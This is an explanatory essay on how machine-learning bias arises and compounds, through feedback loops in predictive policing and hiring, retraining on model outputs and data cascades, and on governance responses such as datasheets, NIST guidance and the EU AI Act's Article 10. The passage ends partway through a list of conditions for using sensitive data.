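### Two districts with equal crime

In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in the North and 40 in the South. The police have one patrol, which finds one incident a day wherever it goes. If the patrol always goes to the district with more records, it never visits the South. After 100 days the North has 160 of the 200 recorded incidents, or 80%.

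Suppose the police instead pick a district at random each day, in proportion to the records. On average, the North then gets 60% of the patrols and 60% of the new incidents, so its expected share stays at 60%. The two rules differ in the same way as those in the cooking example.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the proportional rule in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, here 60 red balls for the North and 40 black ones for the South. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

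When the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on luck in the early draws. The final share follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution, so it has a 95% chance of falling between about 50% and 70%. With only 6 and 4 records at the start, that range widens to about 30% to 86%. The police would not learn from further patrols that the rates are equal, because they keep finding crime in proportion to how often they visit each district.

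Unequal crime makes the loop run away. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. Then

odds that the next record comes from B = odds that the police patrol B × (11 ÷ 10)

The records determine the odds of patrolling B, so those odds tend to rise gradually. Ensign and colleagues prove that all the patrols eventually go to B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

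This may take a very long time, however. If each district starts with 50 records and chance is ignored, B reaches 60% of the records after about 67,000 patrols, or 184 years at one a day. The loop runs much faster if the software discards old records, because new ones then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures for drug use in two areas of Oakland, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed per round. Within 1,000 days the patrols had converged on the area with more drug use, which should have received 56.7% of them.

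Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police are. If these reports match the true crime rate and count as much as incidents the police discover, the formula in the paper puts the busier area's final share at about 60% instead of 56.7%. The error is small, but this result assumes that residents of both areas are equally willing to call the police.

### Discounting what the patrols find

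Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that needs no change to the software. Before adding a discovered incident to the data, the police discard it with a probability equal to that district's share of the patrols. In the example, the North gets 60 of every 100 patrols. Those patrols would find 60 incidents, and the police would keep 40% of them, or 24. The 40 patrols in the South would find 40 incidents, and the police would keep 60%, also 24. The two districts have equal crime and would now add equal numbers of new records, so the old skew slowly fades.

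| How the police choose a district | North's share at the start | After 100 days | After 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the one with more records | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| In proportion to the records (expected share) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion, with the correction (approximate) | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The correction cannot fix the rule in the top row, because a patrol that never visits the South finds no incidents there for the correction to keep. PredPol's algorithm flagged the areas with the highest forecasts for extra attention, so a police force that wanted to use the correction would have to send some patrols to areas with lower forecasts.

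Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 one-year simulations, again choosing areas in proportion to the forecasts. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the right share, whereas the uncorrected ones varied widely from run to run and did not settle there. The method assumes that patrols find crime at a rate that matches the true crime rate in each area. If officers search people more aggressively in one district, its crime will still be overrepresented in the records.

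Predictive policing is still in use, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) ranks it among the most debated police strategies. In September 2026 Techdirt, citing 404 Media, reported that the US Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. This software selects people instead of places, but the same kind of loop could form if the agency trained later models on what the searches found, because the data would cover only the drivers it had chosen to stop.

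### Recruiters who follow a biased model

A feedback loop can also form through people's choices. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from what people searched for, predicted too many from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report a common explanation, which is that Google's search engine had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu, and Flu Trends counted the resulting searches as signs of illness.

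Hiring software usually leaves the final decision to a person, who could in principle filter out its bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were qualified white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

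Participants did the task once without help and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate set on rates of bias from tests of three real language models, then reversed the bias for some participants. In the severe set, all the recommended candidates came from one group. The table covers the eight better-paid of the study's 16 occupations.

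| Recommendations | How often the system favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% |

Under moderate bias, participants reproduced the system's preferences almost exactly. They still went along with severe bias about 90% of the time for these jobs and about 85% for the lower-paid ones, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues overstate the resistance when they write in their commentary that people "pushed back only when the bias was extreme and unmistakable". Some of the remaining disagreement may have been careless or random choices, which can only register as disagreement when they depart from a system that always favours the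 same group.

Participants were also worse at resisting unfamiliar kinds of bias. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices up to 13% less stereotyped, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

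The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters would follow a biased system. Participants had little time and lost nothing by accepting a recommendation, since the qualified candidates were equally good. Wilson and colleagues also had to drop 774 of the 2,300 trials, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of a mistake in the recommendations. But the difference between choices made with and without biased advice is too large for these problems to explain.

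Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such choices return as training data, so bias compounds from one model to the next. Wilson and colleagues tested only half of this loop, because they did not retrain a model. In their data, people did not seem to add much to a moderate bias. A new model that reproduced the participants' choices would favour white candidates about 75% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the old one. The bias would compound only if training or the decision rule enlarged it.

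A less obvious danger is that the new data would look like independent human judgment. A developer would see that recruiters preferred white candidates three times out of four, but would have no sign that the same recruiters had no preference without the software. Amazon's tool did not have this problem because it learned from résumés sent to the company before the tool existed.

### When retraining stays stable

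Developers who collect data from the web may also pick up the output of earlier models. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers worried about training a translation model on its own online translations, so they started to watermark them.

Taori and Hashimoto worked out how far a skew can grow in such a loop. In each round the developer adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model, then retrains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most by which training can push the skew of the output away from the skew of the training data. If δ does not grow as the data accumulate, then after any number of rounds

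total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

where the baseline is the original human data. A rough derivation shows why. After many rounds, the model has labelled a fraction k ÷ (m + k) of the data. If its output is *M* points more skewed than the human data, the training data are M × k ÷ (m + k) points too skewed, and training adds up to δ more. So M can be at most M × k ÷ (m + k) + δ, which rearranges to the formula. The limit is 2δ when people label half of the new examples and 5δ when they label a fifth. With no human labels there is no limit.

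In the most stable test, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved at the same time because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered the update a success.

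The result was much worse for the imSitu photographs of activities. For activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 97% when 80% of the labels were model-made and 95% when half were. Most of the increase came from ordinary training, which added 20 points before the loop began, while the loop added only 5 to 7. The formula was not useful here, because a δ of 20 points allows predictions above 100%.

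For text, the results depended heavily on how the model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, complete sentences for 13 rounds, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model sampled words roughly according to their probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per text. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula predicted. The search method was not guaranteed to keep δ small.

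A loop can also push a quantity down. About 23% of the human texts were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. That share fell to 11.5% with the search method, further from the human baseline, but did not change with sampling.

The formula assumes that human labels are independent of the model, but the hiring experiment gives a reason to doubt this. If people label half of the new examples but copy the model's suggestion for half of those, only a quarter of the labels are independent, and the limit doubles from 2δ to 4δ. A developer therefore needs to know both how many labels came from people and whether those people saw the model's answer first.

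### Ten rounds of political news

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns only from the previous one's text. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote the same number of articles by continuing passages from the originals. The team trained a second model on those articles and repeated the process until they had ten generations after the first. A separate classifier labelled the political slant of each article.

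| Articles | Share that leaned right |
|---|---|
| Original human articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before this training | 46.8% |
| First model trained on the human articles | 53.7% |
| Sixth generation after it | 67.6% |

The slant stopped growing after the sixth generation. As with imSitu, the largest single increase in slant over the human articles appeared before the loop began, and part of it came from GPT-2's original training. One article about the dilemmas behind Donald Trump's immigration policy gradually turned into praise for his character. From the first model onwards, "illegal immigrants" replaced "undocumented immigrant".

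Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 write deterministically so that others could reproduce the results. It therefore never sampled less likely options, and Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback loops were least stable without such sampling. The slant might have grown less with sampling.

The team also tried three remedies:

- **Overfitting**, or training for five times as long so that the model follows its data more closely, slowed the slant at first but not in later generations. It also made the writing worse.
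- **Preservation**, or mixing in a random 10% of the real articles in every round, brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% in the tenth generation.
- **Accumulation**, or training on all the earlier data as well as the newest, brought it down to 42.7%.

*Bias Amplification*, a summary by Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work, states that none of the three stopped the bias from growing. This contradicts the paper's own figures, in which preservation and accumulation both ended well below the first model's 53.7%.

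Preservation did fail in another test, which started with articles from centrist outlets only. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though the team kept mixing in real articles. Wang and colleagues count this as amplification, but the real articles were all centrist, so the output was still less skewed than the human data and was moving closer to it. Real data pull a model towards whatever skew those data have, in this case towards the centre.

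### Growing skew and declining quality

Retraining on generated text can also cause a general loss of quality, known as model collapse. By the tenth generation of retraining without a remedy, the articles were largely incoherent. Their scores on perplexity, a common automatic measure, still improved, because predictable text scores better and repetition is easy to predict.

Collapse comes mainly from sampling error. If a phrase appears once in every 200 sentences and a model writes only 100, there is a 61% chance that the phrase will be missing. The next model cannot learn the phrase from those sentences, and rare material gradually disappears. A skew can also grow without sampling error if each round of training shifts the model in the same direction. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report simulations in which bias increased even without this error.

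They also looked for separate causes inside GPT-2. Of its 9,216 neurons, the small computing units in a network, 3,243 had weights that changed along with political slant and 1,033 had weights that changed along with quality. Only 389 were in both sets, close to the 364 expected by chance. This is consistent with slant and quality changing for different reasons, but these are correlations, and the team did not alter any neurons to see what happened.

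A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. In the centrist test, preservation kept the writing coherent while the slant increased. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing which real articles to keep so that under-represented views count for more. They warn that this would add sampling error, which could bring back the loss of quality.

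## Why data problems are treated as a governance matter

Some of the failures described in earlier sections had remedies that nobody used until outsiders published the problem. Microsoft sharply reduced its errors on darker-skinned women after the Gender Shades audit, and the company behind the American health algorithm worked on a better label after researchers showed what was wrong with using cost. Because of such cases, many people treat data problems as a data governance matter, meaning one for the rules, roles and duties that determine who chooses, checks and documents data, and who is responsible for the results.

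### Compounding data problems in 53 interviews

The best-known evidence on how such problems arise comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The team, at Google, interviewed 53 people who were building AI for fields such as health, farming, credit, road safety and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly Nigeria. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes.

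The team uses "data cascade" for a problem that starts with the data, grows as later work builds on it, and is usually noticed late. Of the 53 people, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one, and 24 (45.3%) had experienced two or more in the same project. The table shows how many people reported each cause, and some reported several.

| Cause | All | India | United States | East and West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
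| Clean training data, messy real world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 62.5% | 42.9% |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | 47.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Conflicting rewards for developers and data collectors | 32.1% | 30.4% | 12.5% | 57.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 12.5% | 35.7% |

The first cause took the longest to notice, sometimes two or three years. For example, developers trained eye disease detection models on spotless images, and the models failed in clinics when the images had specks of dust on them.

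The 92% figure is not an estimate for AI projects in general, because the team recruited people through professional networks and personal contacts, asked them specifically about data, and relied on their memories. The team also did not count similar chains of problems that begin with a model's design, so the study cannot show that data cause more trouble than models do. A cascade also differs from amplification, because it increases the cost and damage of a mistake whether or not the model's output is skewed.

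### From incomplete records to disputed patrols

One participant in India had worked on a model to predict where poachers would strike. The developers trained it on records of past attacks, in effect assuming that these were a fair sample of all attacks. After they deployed it, the people who patrolled the area said the predicted locations were wrong. The developers learned only then, by working with the patrollers, that most attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers were already short of resources, and following the predictions could have concentrated them in some areas while poachers moved to others.

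Testing the model on held-back records would not have revealed this, because those records have the same gap as the training data. Suppose poachers make 100 attacks and the records include only the 30 that happened near roads. A model that predicts 90% of the recorded attacks looks ready to use, but if it predicts none of the unrecorded ones, it predicts only 27 of the 100.

The patrollers knew enough to expose the problem before training began. Sambasivan's team found that developers often consulted such experts only after a model had failed. Wildlife projects then had to find out where poaching usually took place, where the water sources were, and whether a person in the data was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher.

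### Why developers preferred to work on models

The study's title quotes a participant who worked on health care in India. New models bring publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and therefore to reward. Clients expected very high performance and seldom asked about the data behind it, and some developers tuned their models mainly to impress clients in demonstrations. University courses used small, clean datasets, but 74% of the participants had to collect data from scratch.

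The people who recorded the data often had even less reason to do it well. Nurses, farmers and patrollers usually did this work on top of their normal jobs, without adequate pay. One Indian health worker lost interest because her salary was 3,000 rupees a month no matter how good her data were. In another project, 25% to 30% of doctors' recordings were too short to use, and the developers had to explain why length mattered. Paying more did not reliably help, because generous payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind, which skewed the data.

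*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a later summary, recommends standard measures of data quality, promotions and conference places for data work, closer collaboration with experts, and open data banks for poorer countries. The teams with the fewest cascades already worked closely with experts, documented their data and checked new data as they arrived. These habits may have prevented cascades, but well-funded teams can adopt them more easily, so the interviews cannot show how much each one helped.

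### The argument for governance

The case for treating data as a governance matter has four steps:

1. Someone has to choose which groups to count, which label the model should predict, which baseline is acceptable and whether to deploy the model.
2. Accuracy scores cannot settle these choices, because a developer has to make several of them before calculating a score.
3. If nobody is responsible for the choices, they fall to whoever builds the model, who may lack the knowledge or the authority to make them.
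4. Each choice therefore needs an owner with the power to change it, a written record of the reasons, and a review by someone else.

The second step holds even when a developer measures fairness as well as accuracy. According to *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, formal definitions of fairness tend to conflict, so people have to decide which matters most. In an invented example, a tool rates 100 people from each of two groups as at high or low risk of reoffending. In both groups, 60% of those rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk reoffend.

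| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 75 (45 reoffend) | 25 (15 reoffend) |
| Rated low-risk | 25 (5 reoffend) | 75 (15 reoffend) |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Of those, wrongly rated high-risk | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

The tool is equally well calibrated for both groups, yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in the other group. This gap comes from the difference in reoffending rates, 50% and 30%, and cleaning the data will not remove it if those rates are correct. Critics and defenders of COMPAS disagreed over the same kind of conflict. The calculation shows the conflict, but someone still has to decide whether the court should prioritize equal calibration or equal false positive rates.

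Narayanan (2025) discusses organ transplants in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Doctors and the public may care about saving the most years of life, but also about which patients deserve an organ more. The algorithms that now help allocate organs favour saving years of life, and Narayanan argues that this large change in medical ethics happened with little public debate. He considers it a serious problem when a public body leaves such goals to technologists, who have no authority to set them.

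Evidence can still inform a value choice. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, so a defendant must pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify defendants who pose that much risk. A court that accepted this would have no good reason to use such a tool to decide detention, even with a fairer threshold.

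The fourth step is the weakest if it means only a review inside the company. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it had selected using data on cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying area. Narayanan argues that democratic politics should decide how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should remedy, and that a technical definition of fairness will meet fierce resistance if the public does not accept the values behind it. *Five views on the foundations of data science* reports Abeba Birhane's related view that even choosing not to look for bias reflects values, and that nobody should make such choices alone.

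### What technique can settle

An engineer could object that much of this is ordinary technical work. Moving one threshold removed nearly all the measured amplification on the COCO photographs, with no new data for a committee to approve. Adjusting weight decay, an image generator's guidance setting or the way a language model samples words can also change a skew without new data.

This reply is right about much of the problem, but each of these fixes needs a target. For COCO the target was easy to defend, because the classifier mislabeled some women as men and the errors could be counted against the true labels. Nobody can look up the right share of women among generated pictures of surgeons. The table breaks each decision into its parts.

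| Decision | What technique can settle | What people still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Error rates for each group, and how uncertain they are | Which groups to examine, and whether to collect data on them |
| Label | How well a model predicts each candidate label | Which label suits the purpose |
| Baseline | How far the output is from any given baseline | Which baseline is acceptable |
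| Threshold | Which threshold meets a stated target | How many errors of one kind to accept to avoid another |
| Training settings | Which settings reduce amplification, and at what cost in accuracy | How much accuracy to give up |
| Deployment | How often the model is likely to be wrong | Whether to use it, and who answers for mistakes |

In practice, developers often skip the last column. Black, Naidu and colleagues, in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, say that work on bias often consists only of enforcing an arbitrarily chosen measure of fairness. More data will not fill the gap either. Stanford HAI describes a study that challenges the common belief that more data can't hurt a risk model, because such models usually don't measure what their makers want to know.

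Governance has the opposite weakness, because a committee could choose an excellent label, approve every document and still release a classifier with a badly placed threshold. The committee would need someone who can do the measurements in the middle column, just as technical staff would need someone willing to read them.

### Does bias lie in the data or the algorithm?

The best-known argument about this began in June 2020 with PULSE, a research program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces. It searches for a realistic face that would look like the blurred picture at the same low resolution, rather than recovering the original face. When a user gave it a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

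Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the program made everyone look white because its training pictures mainly showed white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and co-wrote the Gender Shades audit, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient collected the exchange and many of the replies.

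LeCun then said he had never meant that data were the only cause. He listed five causes: the data, the features a designer selects, the model's architecture, the goal of training, and how people deploy the system. But he maintained that data were the main cause in most modern systems, because these systems learn their own features. The most efficient remedy, he said, was to show the network equal numbers of each category during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that this remedy is itself an algorithmic choice.

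The evidence on PULSE partly supports both sides. Its creators blamed racially imbalanced data, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after they trained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces, including more non-white ones, from the same blurred picture without retraining anything. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he used the same underlying image model but started the search from different random points. So the data had not made such faces impossible, and the search method affected which faces appeared.

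El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher in the debate, argued that the measure of error matters too. In an invented example, 80 people have a skin-brightness value of 10, 20 people have a value of 5, and a model must guess one number for everyone. The best guess is the mean, 9, if training minimizes the average squared error, and the median, 10, if it minimizes the average absolute error. El Mhamdi is therefore right that the choice has an effect. But he expected the median to make more people look Black, and in this example it gives the lighter value, so developers need to test such choices.

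Sara Hooker, who led the study of compressed networks, argues in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021), an essay excerpted in Machine Learning Times, that repairing the data is expensive. She adds that it works only if developers know in advance which attributes cause the bias and have complete labels for those attributes and all their proxies. For Amazon's hiring tool, that would have meant finding every word on a résumé that hinted at gender. Changing the model may be cheaper. According to FinRegLab's summary of the essay, accuracy for underrepresented groups can depend on how long the model is trained and on the use of differential privacy, a technique that hides individuals' data.

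The controlled experiments with inverted colours suggest a way to reconcile these views. In those experiments, amplification required a skew in the data, and the network's size and training time helped determine how strong the amplification was. This does not cover every case, since many weak clues can make a classifier over-predict one label even when the labels are equally common.

The dispute matters for governance because it affects who has to act. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist who joined the exchange, objected that blaming data "moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm". *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, the later version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, objects that LeCun's remark treats data as separate from the process that produced them. Someone chose the PULSE training pictures, and someone else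 chose to build on a model trained with them. A rule that covered only data collection would not apply to the decision to build on that model or to the choice of search method.

### Datasheets and the NIST guidance

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) had already proposed a way to record such choices. Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet listing each part's characteristics and recommended uses, and the paper proposes that dataset makers do the same by answering questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. A datasheet for the poaching records could have stated who reported the attacks and which areas nobody patrolled.

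The American standards agency NIST takes a wider view in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), known as Special Publication 1270. It distinguishes three kinds of bias:

- **Systemic bias** comes from the procedures of institutions that favour some groups.
- **Statistical and computational bias** comes from unrepresentative samples and from errors in how a model processes them.
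- **Human bias** comes from how people think, including how they interpret a model's output.

The publication warns that technical work concentrates on the second kind and neglects the others. It also recommends organisational measures, including monitoring a system after deployment, giving people a way to challenge its results, keeping documentation and naming those accountable. The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how much bias is too much.

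Evidence that documentation changes practice is limited. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often. This shows that a datasheet can help people notice a problem, but not that it would lead them to build a better model under the pressures of a real job.

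Many datasets lack full documentation. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset pages on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The makers wrote least about the risks and limits of using the data, which matter most here.

The Google interviews include examples of how good records can save data. A medical robotics project lost four months of data because its records lacked essential details and collaborators had changed the format. An American fish-farming project was able to save a large dataset collected on a rare ocean expedition because its field notes were thorough enough to include the time of a lunch break. The team that took those notes later needed them, whereas a datasheet mainly helps strangers, so its author has less reason to write it carefully.

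Documentation can also come too late or address the wrong question. The PULSE team added a section on bias and a model card, a similar document for models, only after users had exposed the problem. Narayanan notes that companies advertise their hiring software as having passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent test of whether its software predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video, the video-interview tool Retorio gave the video a much higher score. A tool that did this equally to men and women could still pass an audit for gender bias.

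A record is useful only if someone who can act on it reads it. In a 2019 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal proposes that companies adopt codes of conduct and write impact statements, and that the law protect employees who reveal problems. She turns to companies because they know far more than the public about their own systems and because lawmakers have been reluctant to act. Protecting employees is important to her argument because trade secrecy can otherwise keep the best-informed people silent.

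### A registry, tighter standards, a tax and shared liability

In a 2026 commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues call for stronger incentives to correct bias in language models. They argue that people and organisations have reduced bias in their own decisions when they tracked it openly and had reasons to correct it. They propose borrowing rules from other industries to create the same conditions for language models. Lehr, one of the three, discloses owning shares in Cangrade, a company involved in removing bias from machine learning. According to the disclosure, Cangrade does not build language models or expect to profit from the publication.

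The first proposal is a public registry of biases. Independent auditors would run the same tests on every model, including indirect tests like those that revealed prejudice about dialect, and publish the results for each version. This is the most useful of the proposals because it could show whether biases grow from one generation to the next, which existing studies do not establish.

A registry would still depend on choices about testing. Some models show much less hidden bias when they reason before answering, so auditors would have to test them with and without reasoning or decide which setting resembles normal use. Developers could also train their models to pass published tests while other biases remained. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask for a broad set of tests that covers neglected biases, such as judging people by their faces. This would make it harder, but not impossible, for a model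 to pass while still biased in other ways.

The second proposal is modeled on American efficiency rules for refrigerators and heating systems, which regulators tighten gradually. New models could not be more biased than the current standard allows. But bias, unlike energy use, has no single unit of measurement. A new model might improve on race but get worse on faces, and a regulator would have to decide whether it had met the standard.

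This problem is worse for the proposed bias tax, modelled on the American tax on cars that use too much fuel. The tax would depend on how biased a model was and how widely it sold, so each model would need one overall bias score. The scores below are invented.

| | Gender bias | Face bias | Average, equal weights | Average, gender counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
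| Model B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.21 |

Model A would be taxed at the higher rate if the weights were equal and at the lower rate if gender counted for more. No measurement can determine the weights, so the tax would require the kind of political decision that Narayanan describes. A tax is also better suited to harms that the law tolerates in moderation, such as those from fuel use, than to discrimination that the law forbids.

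Marin-Llobet and colleagues also propose keeping highly biased models out of high-stakes uses, much as regulators restrict a drug with dangerous side effects for vulnerable patients. This looks more workable, because an auditor can test a model on a specific task. A hospital, for example, can check whether a model underestimates the needs of Black patients without having an overall bias score. The approach is harder to apply to language models, because one model can serve thousands of purposes and its developer may not know about most of them.

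Shared liability would address that division of responsibility more directly. If mouldy drywall makes a new building unsafe, the manufacturer shares liability with the contractor. In the same way, an AI developer would share liability with the organisation that uses its model, and would bear more of it if it had not disclosed a bias that made the use risky. This could close the gap in accountability left by the American health algorithm, whose seller could defend it as an accurate predictor of cost. Narayanan describes a similar pattern in which companies promise full automation but, when errors occur, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

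Shared liability might not work if any disclosure reduced a developer's share. Companies could then attach long lists of possible biases to every product, and a small employer would have no practical way to check them. A better rule would reduce the developer's share only for disclosing test results that concern the customer's actual use. Victims would also have to find out that a model had treated them unfairly, which a rejected job applicant can rarely do alone.

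The commentary's most modest request, and perhaps the easiest to justify, is that companies give bias researchers the kind of access some other safety evaluators have begun to receive. This access would cover versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, older models that companies would otherwise retire, and information about data sources. Researchers could then measure where a bias enters and whether training enlarges it. Companies have little reason to grant this access voluntarily, and the European Union already imposes some legal duties concerning training data.

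## The European Union's rules on training data

Datasheets and the NIST guidance are voluntary, but the European Union has written similar checks into law. Article 10 of its AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to state what they assume their data measure, to look for bias and to identify gaps. As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 10, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by a year or more.

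### Which systems the rules cover, and when

The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk systems closely and leaves most others alone. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when the Act was first proposed, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses fall into eight areas, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The products include medical devices that already need outside approval. Duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

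Hiring tools are on the high-risk list, but image generators and chatbots are not high-risk in themselves. Predictive policing is harder to classify. The Act bans software that uses profiling alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but PredPol predicted where crimes would happen, so the ban would not obviously have covered it. The Commission issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the same time as the Omnibus, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

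*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay mainly to technical standards and national enforcement authorities not being ready on time. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position with fixed dates, and the final law has them, so the duties will begin on schedule even if the standards are unfinished.

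Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not significantly changed.

### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as amended by the Omnibus. Its second paragraph requires developers to manage their training and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose, and lists eight things this must cover:

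- (a) design choices
- (b) how the developer collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting them
- (c) preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and combining
- (d) assumptions, especially about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"
- (e) whether enough suitable data are available
- (f) possible biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
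- (g) measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- (h) gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them

Clause (d) concerns proxies. It would have required the developers of the anti-poaching model, for instance, to state that they were treating recorded attacks as a fair sample of all attacks. A patroller who read that statement could have corrected the assumption before training began. Clause (f) covers only biases with serious consequences, so it would probably not apply to a photo classifier that exaggerates how often women cook.

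The third paragraph requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the groups on whom the system will be used. The Commission's summary leaves out the qualifiers and calls for data that are representative and free of errors, but it has no legal force, so developers do not need perfect data.

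The fourth paragraph requires data to reflect the place and circumstances of use, to the extent needed for the system's purpose. This would apply to the eye disease models that were trained on clean images and then failed in clinics with dusty equipment. For high-risk systems that do not learn from data, such as those built on hand-written rules, the final paragraph applies the requirements only to test data.

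Developers must document how they comply, and national authorities can inspect the documentation. But outside assessors will not routinely check most systems before they go on sale. Among the listed uses, the Omnibus provides for such assessors only in biometrics, so the maker of a hiring tool will assess the tool's compliance itself. For medical devices that need outside approval, outside assessors will also check the data.

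### Permission to use sensitive data

Checking for bias often requires information that European privacy law restricts. The law's "special categories" of data include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A developer can therefore compare a hiring tool's scores for men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data, but needs a special legal basis to compare scores by ethnicity.

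The original Act provided one in Article 10(5), which the Omnibus deleted and replaced with a new Article 4a. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the permission is still limited to what is "strictly necessary" and that its six conditions barely changed:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
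2. The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date methods, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
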